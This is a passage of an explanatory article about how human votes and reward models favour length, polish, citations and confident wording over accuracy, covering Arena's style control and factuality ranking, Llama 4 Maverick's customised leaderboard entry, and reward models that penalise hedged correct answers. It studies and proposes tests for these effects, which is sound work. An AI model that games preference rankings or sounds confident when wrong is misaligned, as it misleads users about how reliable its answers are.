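| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
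| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They clearly overestimated the models on the multiple-choice questions, and slightly on the trivia questions. Part of the overestimate may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the chosen questions but 63% of the full set, and GPT-4o mini on 63% of the chosen questions but 85% of the full set. Someone with a fair idea of how good these models usually are would therefore have guessed too high. This wouldn't explain the low AUC,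 which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how confident the model sounded ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. Participants trusted short explanations more than none, and long ones more than short ones. The evidence for the difference between long and short was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that the data were 25 times more probable if length mattered than if it didn't. Yet longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

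The last column of the table comes from this experiment, but no participant saw a system that matched its wording to its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated one afterwards by keeping only the judgements where the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence, for example "not sure" on a low-confidence answer. They chose the cut-offs between the three levels on the same data, which makes the result look better. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried still gave an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, both better than with ordinary explanations. Matching the wording did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, probably because they knew too little to correct an answer they doubted.

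### Citations that nobody opens

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines that cite sources for their sentences (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). Thirty-four trained crowd workers rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5, then checked whether the cited pages supported it. The answers averaged 4.48 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness, but citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

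| System | Usefulness (1–5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Usefulness and citation accuracy had a correlation of −0.96. This can be reproduced from the four averages in the table, so it compares four products and is weak evidence about individual answers. Liu and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't require raters to have been misled. Bing Chat often copied its sources closely, which made its citations accurate but sometimes left the question unanswered. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied text about biological evolution, which raters were right to find less useful.

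YouChat's row is more worrying. It had the highest usefulness rating although its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine, so missing support evidently didn't cost it much before raters opened the links. (An unsupported sentence can still be true, and Liu and colleagues did not check the facts themselves.)

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied citations in a much larger set of votes. They opened a section of Chatbot Arena for models with web search and collected 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula with the differences between the two answers in features such as length and number of citations, each with its own weight. The weight for length was 0.334, so an answer one unit ahead on length wins an otherwise even match 58% of the time. The weight for the number of citations was 0.209, so an answer one unit ahead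 on citations wins such a match 55% of the time. Arena's style control, which corrects its rankings for length and formatting, works on the same principle.

Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported their claim had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. This suggests that voters count citations without opening them.

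It may well be right, but the votes don't prove it. The analysis is correlational, as the researchers say, and answers with many citations may be better in ways the formula leaves out. "Irrelevant" also covers sources loosely related to the claim, so the claim could still be true and useful. Measuring how much the citations themselves affect the votes would require adding and removing them on the same answers.

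### Separating merit from cover

Some preference for polish is reasonable, because a reader who can't follow a correct answer gains nothing from it. The students who saw the expressive lectures did learn more. Voters in Search Arena favoured length less for simple factual questions, where its weight was 0.156, compared with 0.334 overall. In *Style Over Substance*, experts too found the longer correct answers more helpful than the short ones.

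This objection is sound, but it applies only to correct answers. A test therefore has to vary the presentation while keeping the claims the same, and include deliberate errors to see whether raters penalise a wrong answer less when it is well presented. That takes four versions of each answer. Here are invented average scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Plain | Polished | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
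| Correct answer | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Answer with a seeded error | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Cost of the error | 1.0 | 0.3 | |

Polish raises the score of the correct answer by 0.8, which may well be deserved. It also reduces the penalty for the error from 1.0 to 0.3, and that drop of 0.7 suggests that polish hides the error. If the penalty had been 1.0 in both columns, polish would have raised every score by the same amount without hiding anything.

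As in the test of tone, a separate group should mark errors, to show whether raters miss more of them in polished answers. If d doesn't change, either raters see the errors and forgive them, or the polished answers score so close to the top of the scale that there is little room for a difference. The researcher can also ask readers a few questions about the content, as in the experiment with the 207 students. If polish improves their results, the 0.8 reflects merit and not just taste.

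This design needs a large sample. Detecting a change in the score penalty for an error takes twice as many ratings per version as detecting an equally large difference between two versions. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5-point drop in that penalty requires about 7.84 × 4 × 1.5² / 0.5² ≈ 280 independent ratings for each of the four versions.

Each feature needs its own kind of rewriting:

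- For smooth wording, the plain version should be clumsy but grammatical, because raters may take spelling mistakes as a sign of a careless source.
- For formatting, the researcher can put the same sentences into lists under headings, in the same order.
- For citations, the same text can appear with supporting links, with irrelevant links and with none. Recording whether raters open the links shows whether they use them to check anything.
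- For length, one version should add only restatement and another should add true, relevant detail. If raters like both additions equally, they are rewarding the number of words.

Longer answers can also hide errors because they contain more claims to check. Suppose a rater has time to check three claims, picks them at random and recognises a false one whenever they check it. They would find a single false claim 75% of the time in an answer with four claims, but 25% of the time in an answer with twelve. They would miss the error more often in the longer answer even if they had no preference for length. Running the test once with a fixed time limit and once with time proportional to the number of claims shows how much of the drop in d comes from lack of time.

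## Separating style from accuracy in large sets of votes

The tests of tone and polish need answers that researchers have rewritten and raters they can instruct, and a public voting site has neither. Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, had more than five million votes by February 2026, from visitors who wrote their own requests and checked the answers as much or as little as they liked. Nobody can train these visitors after the fact, so any correction has to come from the analysis. In 2024 the site began to offer a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, and in July 2026 it added one that combines the votes with the results of automatic fact-checking.

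### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula

The ordinary formula explains every vote by the strengths of the two models, θi and θj. If people like long answers, a long-winded model simply gets a higher θ. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group then behind the site, tried to take this out by adding a term for each measurable difference in style:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))).

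Here z₁ to z₄ are the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headings and bold text, and each γ is the weight voters appear to give to one of these differences. The site fits all the θs and γs to the same votes. Its new ranking, called style control, uses only the θs, which estimate how often one model would beat another if their answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS measured length in tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, and used the relative difference, (a − b) / (a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then normalised the differences to make the weights comparable, so one unit is probably a standard deviation.

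| Features in the equation | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the equation includes all four features, an answer one unit longer than its rival wins an otherwise even match 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 points on the Elo-style scale. An answer one unit ahead on lists, headings and bold text together gains only about 13 points.

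The weight for lists is more than three times as large when the equation leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a term for length, the weight for lists includes some of the effect of length. The weight for length, 0.249, may be inflated in the same way, because longer answers may be more complete or more often correct and the equation has no term for either. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes it both longer and better.

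### Which models moved

The table shows some of the models whose ranks LMSYS reported in August 2024. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | Votes alone | Length removed | Formatting removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
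| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had tied with much larger ones, fell the most in this group. On hard requests, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. LMSYS's summary also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its tables show that the model stayed in 6th place overall and moved from 4th to 3rd on hard requests.

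Claude 3 Opus gained eight places from the correction for formatting and only two from the correction for length, although length has a much larger weight. The size of a correction depends on the weight multiplied by the difference in style, so Opus's answers presumably had much less formatting than its rivals' but weren't much shorter. A model's rise under style control therefore depends on its own style as well as on voters' taste. Part of the eight-place gain also comes from the inflated formatting weights in the second row of the first table.

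### Style and quality are hard to pull apart

Strong models may write longer answers, which would make length look valuable even if raters didn't care about it. The equation controls for this by giving each model its own θ for its average quality. The weights then come mostly from comparing votes on the same pair of models, for example whether A beats B more often on questions where A's answer is unusually long.

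Liu (2026) shows why estimates of how style affects votes should account for the strength of the models. Liu predicted the winners of 98,000 Arena votes from 11 features of the text, including word count, bullet points, and scores for hedging and flattery, without using information about which models had written the answers. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is chance. Among votes on models whose overall win rates were within 5 percentage points of each other, the AUC fell to 0.585 and the weight for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent reward for length came from strong models writing longer answers.

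Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner among evenly matched models, but an AUC of 0.585 is too close to chance to support this. Even that small edge over chance may partly reflect the quality of the answers. Two equally strong models don't do equally well on every question, and the one that gives the better answer to a question may also format it better.

The same problem shows up more clearly in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival ranking based on comparisons that users make during their ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Scale AI added a term for loading time to the same kind of equation and found that people preferred answers that took longer to load. It suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but says that something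 it didn't measure could also be the cause.

Models that reason at length before answering also load more slowly. When Scale AI removed the effect of loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd to 7th place. But on difficult requests, Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it. Part of the wait on those requests came from reasoning that improved the answers, so correcting for loading time also removes some of the credit for that improvement.

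Other corrections are easier to defend than those for length and formatting. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into chats with a single model. These votes favoured the model on the left of the screen and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term to the equation for each bias. An answer doesn't become better by appearing on the left, so correcting for that bias removes nothing of value. But length and formatting can help the reader, and the votes don't show how much of their effect is deserved.

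LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it wanted to run randomised trials. These could vary length and layout deliberately, as the tests of polish do.

### Cheerful answers and confident ones

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emojis and tone. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. But in the regression, the weight was only 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. The weight for emojis was close to zero. The 64% figure compares answers by different models, and the very positive ones may have won for other reasons, such as being longer.

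Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to requests such as "Roast me", where the user asked for an insult. For some requests, then, tone is part of the substance of the answer.

None of these features measures how sure an answer sounds. "Great question! I think it might be Rome" is cheerful but hedged, while "New York is further north" is neutral in tone, confident and wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers marked fewer factual errors in assertive answers, and style control doesn't correct for that, with or without sentiment. A count of hedges would be easy to add to the equation, but it would have the same problem as length. If a model hedges when it is likely to be wrong, its hedged answers should lose more often, and the correction would wrongly offset those losses.

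### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called, which put it in second place. The experimental version was not the one people could download.

Three days after the announcement, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected companies to (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its rules. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the old rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental"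 in the entry's name. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation, that the company had trained its models on test sets.

In the released comparisons, the experimental version of Llama 4 gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that this version fell from 2nd to 5th place with style control on. The downloadable version entered the ranking in 32nd place.

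Meta had two versions of a model under the same name, one of them customised for human preference, which allows a rough check on style control. Correcting for length and formatting moved the customised version down three places, while replacing it with the ordinary version moved the name down thirty, to 32nd. The two drops aren't directly comparable, because the 32nd place is a rank without style control. Gaps between neighbouring models were also often small, so rank exaggerates some differences. Either voters liked things about the customised version that LMArena's four features didn't capture, or its answers were better for chatting. The sentiment correction, which Chen and colleagues published in the same month, also lowered its rank and may have captured some of what those features missed.

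The votes show that a company can raise a model's rank a long way by training it for the people who vote, and that correcting for a few visible features undoes only part of this gain. A company that knows which features are corrected for can also look for others that the correction leaves out. The votes don't show whether the customised version was less accurate.

### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

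Checking individual votes can show whether voters pick wrong answers. Surge AI says that it analysed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer wrongly claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9 × 13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In the other, the winning answer misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*.

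Surge AI sells human ratings, so it has a commercial reason to make unpaid votes look worthless. *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, investor research from Sacra, lists Surge among the companies whose public benchmarks help sell data and evaluation products.

The bigger weakness is that Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew which answer had won, or how it treated ties. This makes the 52% disagreement rate hard to interpret. If the reviewers also had to pick one of two answers, a random voter would disagree with them half of the time, so Arena's voters would be no better than chance. But if the reviewers could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", a random voter would disagree with them about 75% of the time, and 52% would mean that the votes contain information. With 500 votes, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points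 either way.

The votes in Liu's data were not random, because a model's overall win rate predicted the winner with an AUC of about 0.73 when the two models differed a lot. Visitors could still share the same mistaken preference, but two examples are not enough to show that.

Surge AI calls the votes "52% Wrong" in its heading, but it claims only to have disagreed with them. A disagreement may be a matter of taste, as it often was in the MultiPref dataset. A useful review would report the factual cases separately. For example, it would take 500 votes in which independent experts agree that only one answer contains a serious error, and count how often that answer won.

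### Checking the claims instead of the style

Arena's factuality ranking applies a version of this idea on a large scale, with software in place of experts. As Arena describes it, the company samples comparisons at random, breaks both answers into single claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "Katara should have been with Zuko, not Aang." A system of search agents then looks for evidence online and gives each claim a probability of being true. Arena adjusts these probabilities against a set of claims it has already checked, so that claims with a probability of 80% should turn out true about 80% of the time.

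The next step turns each checked comparison into something like a vote. Let tA and tB be the average probabilities for the claims in answers A and B. The result for A is

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(tA − tB) / T)).

Here y is a soft outcome, a number between 0 and 1 that replaces a plain win or loss. If the two averages are equal, y is 0.5, and the further A is ahead, the closer y gets to 1. The temperature T controls how quickly y approaches 1. Arena set T so that the soft outcomes vary as much as the human votes do.

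Finally, Arena looks for one set of ratings that fits both kinds of result. In outline, it chooses the θs that minimise

(1 − w) × Lvotes(θ) + w × Lfacts(θ) + a small penalty,

where Lvotes measures how badly the ratings predict the human votes and Lfacts how badly they predict the soft outcomes. The penalty keeps the ratings from becoming extreme. The weight w is 25% by default. At 0% the ranking would be the ordinary one, and at 100% human preference would play no part. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), users can switch the factuality ranking on, but they can't change the weight, and the default leaderboard still uses preference alone.

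By the launch, Arena had labelled over 2 million claims from about 130,000 comparisons in its main text ranking and 40,000 in its ranking of models with web search.

| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | more than 1.3 million | more than 700,000 |
| Comparisons with a checkable claim in at least one answer | 76% | 88% |
| Claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Claims judged true | 87% | 89% |

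Answers often contain several claims, so a rate of 87% per claim means a lower share of error-free answers. If errors were random, an answer with five claims would be error-free only 0.87⁵ ≈ 50% of the time, and a search answer with ten claims 31% of the time. Errors probably cluster in weak answers, so the true share should be higher. But a voter comparing two answers will still often see at least one false claim.

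### A worked example

In an invented example, the claims in model A's answers have an average probability of being true of 0.92, against 0.80 for model B's, and T is 0.1. A's soft outcome is then 1 / (1 + exp(−0.12 / 0.1)) ≈ 0.77, but A wins only 40% of the human votes.

With just two models, the combined loss is smallest when A's predicted win rate is the weighted average of the two results, which is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.77 ≈ 49%. Including the fact-checks therefore raises A's win rate from 40% to about 49%, which cuts B's lead on the Elo-style scale from about 70 points to about 5.

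Even if A won every fact-check, with a soft outcome of 1, it would need a third of the votes to draw level, because 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 = 0.5. A third of the votes corresponds to a deficit of about 120 points, which is the most that accuracy can make up for in this two-model case.

The example is simplified. A real ranking fits many models at once, so A's rating also depends on its results against the others. The calculation ignores the small penalty and assumes that each of the two losses is an average per comparison, so the number of votes doesn't matter. It also assumes that A's lead in accuracy is the same in every comparison, which affects the result. If A led by 0.32 in half of the comparisons and trailed by 0.08 in the rest, its average lead would still be 0.12, but its average soft outcome would be only 0.64. A would then finish about 29 points behind instead of 5. An occasional large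 lead raises A's rating less than a steady lead with the same average, because the soft outcome can't go above 1.

### Answers that make no claims

An answer with no checkable claims can't contain a false one, so a ranking by accuracy needs rules for such answers. Arena's rules are as follows.

| Checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| In both answers | The soft outcome |
| In one answer, and true on the whole | A tie |
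| In one answer, and false on the whole | A loss for the answer that made them |
| In neither | None; only the human vote counts |

The rule scores saying nothing above being wrong. This is fair to a model that admits ignorance, but it also rewards a less accurate model for staying vague. In the worked example, B's soft outcome is 0.23 when it makes claims, and 0.5 when it makes none and A's claims are true. Arena relies on human votes to penalize vagueness, since people seldom like an empty answer. That should work as long as voters notice that an answer is empty, but they may not notice if it is fluent and full of generalities.

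The averages also don't measure how much an answer tells the reader. Arena gives the example of a very informative answer with 90% of its claims true and a short answer whose few claims are all true. It expects most people to prefer the informative answer unless the stakes are extremely high, but with T = 0.1, the short answer would get a soft outcome of 0.73. Every claim within an answer has the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the average as much as a wrong dose. Arena admits that its checking is "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason for leaving most of the weight with the human votes.

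### Who gained, and how preference relates to accuracy

As the weight on factuality increases, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models mostly gain or hold their scores, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models mostly lose or hold theirs. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 drop sharply. Arena also found that preference scores had risen over time for nearly all companies, but only OpenAI's factuality had also improved steadily. Models made the fewest errors on mathematical tasks and the most on legal and government ones.

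Across models, preference and factuality had a weak positive correlation. The models people like are, on the whole, slightly more accurate, and there is no sign that voters systematically favour inaccurate ones. But preference scores alone are a poor guide to which of two models is more accurate.

The weak correlation has several possible causes besides careless voting. If most of the models on the site are about equally accurate, differences in accuracy can explain little of the variation in votes. Errors by the automatic checkers add noise to the factuality scores, which also weakens the correlation. And people vote for many good reasons unrelated to claims that can be checked on the web, especially when they ask for a poem or a piece of code.

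Arena also reports that most of the top models by preference lose points as the weight rises. This drop would be likely even if voters ignored accuracy, because when two measures are only weakly related, the leaders on one are usually closer to average on the other. The drop is therefore not evidence that pleasing voters makes models less accurate.

### How far to trust the checkers

Arena's announcement doesn't include its checkers' error rate, which matters a great deal when most claims are true. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built in 2025 was right on 87.7% of sentences. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 12.3% of true claims and wrongly accepts 12.3% of false ones. If it judged 87% of claims true, the actual share of true claims would be (0.87 − 0.123) / (1 − 2 × 0.123) ≈ 99%, and nearly all the claims it judged false would be true.

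Arena's checkers are newer and may be better, and Arena adjusts their probabilities against verified claims to remove this kind of error. The adjustment works for claims like those in the verified set, but the checkers may still be less reliable for some models than for others. A model that gives more obscure or more recent facts may lose points because the evidence is hard to find online.

The checkers could also share the faults of the models they check. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of language models used as judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of performance. Arena reported in September 2026 that such judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do. Both results are about judges that pick the better of two answers, and checking a single claim against web pages depends much less on taste. But a checker that runs on the same model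 that wrote an answer may accept the same unreliable source. The remedy is to have experts who don't know which model made a claim recheck a few hundred claims per model, and to report the checkers' error rate for each model.

An outsider would be best placed to do this, because Arena has an interest in the result. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to model developers and other businesses, so the companies it ranks can also be its customers. The factuality ranking addresses a long-standing criticism of Arena's product, and Arena designed the method, runs it and reports how well it works.

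Arena also has a strong reason to be fair. Sacra points out that the public leaderboard is Arena's main asset, and that any suspicion that it favours paying customers would damage it. This is a good reason to doubt that Arena would crudely favour one company, but it applies less well to choices such as the 25% weight or the temperature, which change the order of the models in ways nobody would notice as bias. For style control, LMSYS released the votes, the style data and the code, so Liu and others could test the analysis. The factuality ranking needs the same openness, including the claims, the evidence and the checkers' verdicts.

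### What each method can show

| | Style control | Factuality ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information it needs | Counts of tokens, headings, lists and bold text | A verdict on every checkable claim |
| What it can show | How much a model's rank depends on length and layout | Whether popular models also make more accurate claims |
| What it removes or adds by mistake | Real merit that goes with length or layout | Checkers' errors, and penalties for trivial slips |
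| What it misses | Errors in answers of any style; confident tone | Omissions, bad reasoning, and claims with no evidence on the web |
| How a developer could exploit it | Use a kind of polish that the equation doesn't count | Make fewer or vaguer claims |

Style control is useful for questions about presentation, such as whether a small model ranks high because of the layout of its answers. It should not be used to measure accuracy, because a model that gives short, plain, wrong answers can gain from it. The factuality ranking is better for accuracy, since it at least accounts for the claims. Neither ranking shows how voters responded to errors they saw, because style control leaves errors out and the factuality ranking adds them after the vote.

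A researcher with both the votes and the claim checks could get closer by adding the difference in average truth, t, to the style equation with a weight of its own, δ:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄ + δt))).

If δ is close to zero, voters give accuracy little or no credit once the model and its style are accounted for. If the γs shrink when t is added to the equation, part of the apparent preference for style was a preference for better information. Fitting the equation separately to short and long answers would show whether length weakens the reward for accuracy, much as the four-version test does for polish.

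Even this would not show why an inaccurate answer wins. Suppose that flawed answers get 45% of the votes against sound ones. A rough formula for that share is (1 − d) × s, where d is the share of errors voters catch and s is how often they choose the flawed answer when they miss the error. Voters who catch 10% of the errors and otherwise choose at random would produce 45% (0.9 × 0.5). So would voters who catch 40% but, when they miss an error, choose the flawed answer 75% of the time because it is more assertive or polished (0.6 × 0.75). Both groups need help with checking, but the second also needs answers matched for style. To tell the groups apart, the researcher has to return to seeded errors and ask raters to mark what they noticed.

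## Checking whether reward models copy the preference for confident answers

Developers use raters' votes to train models as well as to rank them. In RLHF, a reward model fitted to raters' choices scores new answers that no rater has seen. If it has learned to give hedged answers lower scores, it will do so even when the doubt is justified. Hosking and colleagues suspected a similar effect when they found Llama 2 more assertive than Command at equal quality.

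A mild preference among raters can grow a lot on the way. If β is the weight of RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best balance between the reward r and that penalty is, in theory,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose the hedged version of an answer over the plain one 45% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of hedging by exp(−0.2 / 0.1) ≈ 0.14, so a model that hedged 30% of its answers would end up hedging about 5% of them. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it moves towards it.

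### Testing each step

The reworded answers from the test of tone also work here, as long as the researcher has an answer key.

| Step | Test | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choose | Show them the same answer in plain, hedged and emphatic wording | How often each wording wins |
| A reward model learns from the choices | Score the same three wordings | The win rates that the scores predict, against the raters' real ones |
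| The reward model scores new answers | Have a model write, say, 32 answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score | Errors and hedges in the kept answers, against a random pick |

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into a predicted win rate. If raters pick the plain wording 55% of the time and the formula gives 90% from the reward model's scores, the preference is stronger in the model than in the raters. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, is a substitute for full training that takes less compute.

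### Hedges in the training data

*Relying on the Unreliable*, the 2024 study of how much people rely on answers with different opening phrases, also looked for the preference in training data. Zhou and colleagues searched four public datasets of choices between texts for hedges and emphatic phrases. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Each choice has one chosen and one rejected text, so about 47% of the hedged texts were chosen.

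The researchers expected the chosen texts to contain more emphatic phrases, but found slightly fewer (2.72% against 2.95%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones.

We can't tell from these counts how much of the penalty was deserved, since some hedged texts may have been worse. One of the four datasets is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", which suggests that some of its choices didn't come from people.

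### What the reward model learned

Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about countries' capitals with responses worded in 30 common ways, and compared its scores with how often people had relied on such wordings.

| Wording | People relied on it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's...") | 86.3% | 4.03 |
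| Emphatic ("I'm certain it's...") | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") | 9.5% | −1.86 |

Reward models' scores usually follow the Bradley–Terry scale. If these do, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged wording means the plain answer should win more than 99% of the time. Raters' choices in the data were much closer to even, so the reward model seems to have exaggerated their preference, at least on this kind of question. Capital cities are an extreme case, because a plain answer is the best one if it's correct, and the training data covered many other tasks.

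People relied on plain and emphatic wording about equally, but the reward model scored plain wording 3.2 points higher. Raters and the reward model both mainly penalised doubt. Training on such scores should therefore produce plain, unhedged claims more than phrases like "I'm absolutely certain". A developer who looks for overconfidence by counting words such as "definitely" would miss these claims, so it is better to count wrong answers that contain no hedge.

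### Hedged right answers against direct wrong ones

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) retested the 2023 OpenAssistant model alongside four newer reward models, including the top model on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer. They used questions with known answers from four benchmarks covering maths, reasoning and general knowledge. They worded each answer either as "The answer is..." or as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

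For questions that a reward model can answer, the researchers argue that its scores should follow this order:

r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct).

All five models generally scored a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, scored the hedged version higher for only 0.7% of wrong answers to maths questions. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time.

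The comparison between a hedged right answer and a direct wrong one, as in the example about Rome and New York, is the most important for accuracy. The table shows, averaged over the four benchmarks, how much accuracy each model lost when the right answer had a hedge and how often it still scored that answer above the direct wrong one. The corrected figures come from a method Fein and colleagues designed to remove the bias.

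| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge (points) | Lost after correction | Hedged right answer wins | Wins after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 9.4 | −3.6 | 40% | 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 28% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 53% | 74% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 46% | 72% |

On average, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points when the right answer had a hedge. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, by 9.4 points, from about 49% to 40%. It was no better than chance even without the hedges, so it had little accuracy to lose. The larger 2025 models scored many of the right answers higher without the hedges, but often scored the wrong answer higher when the right one included a single cautious clause.

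The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of a right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong.

### Taking the hedging signal out

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from that list. Fein and colleagues collected these lists for several hundred answers per benchmark, each with and without the hedge. They subtracted the average list for the direct versions from the average for the hedged ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which captures what the hedge changes inside the model. They then removed that direction from every new answer before the model computed its score:

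h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

Here p·h measures how far the answer lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. With α = 1, the score can no longer depend on that direction. For example, if h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), h′ would be (0, 4). The method needs no retraining.

After the correction, hedging the right answer barely lowered its score. The reward models also began to score hedges differently depending on whether they could answer the question. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct right answer above the hedged one 65.4% of the time on questions it ranked correctly, but only 33.7% of the time on the others. So the reward model did contain information about its own uncertainty, but a general penalty for hedging had hidden it.

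Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, although the formal test would have allowed a generous loss of up to five points. When the corrected and original models chose different answers from that benchmark, a language model judge rated the corrected models' choices as more uncertain. This shows that the correction also affects choices on ordinary requests, but not that the extra hedges appear where they are warranted.

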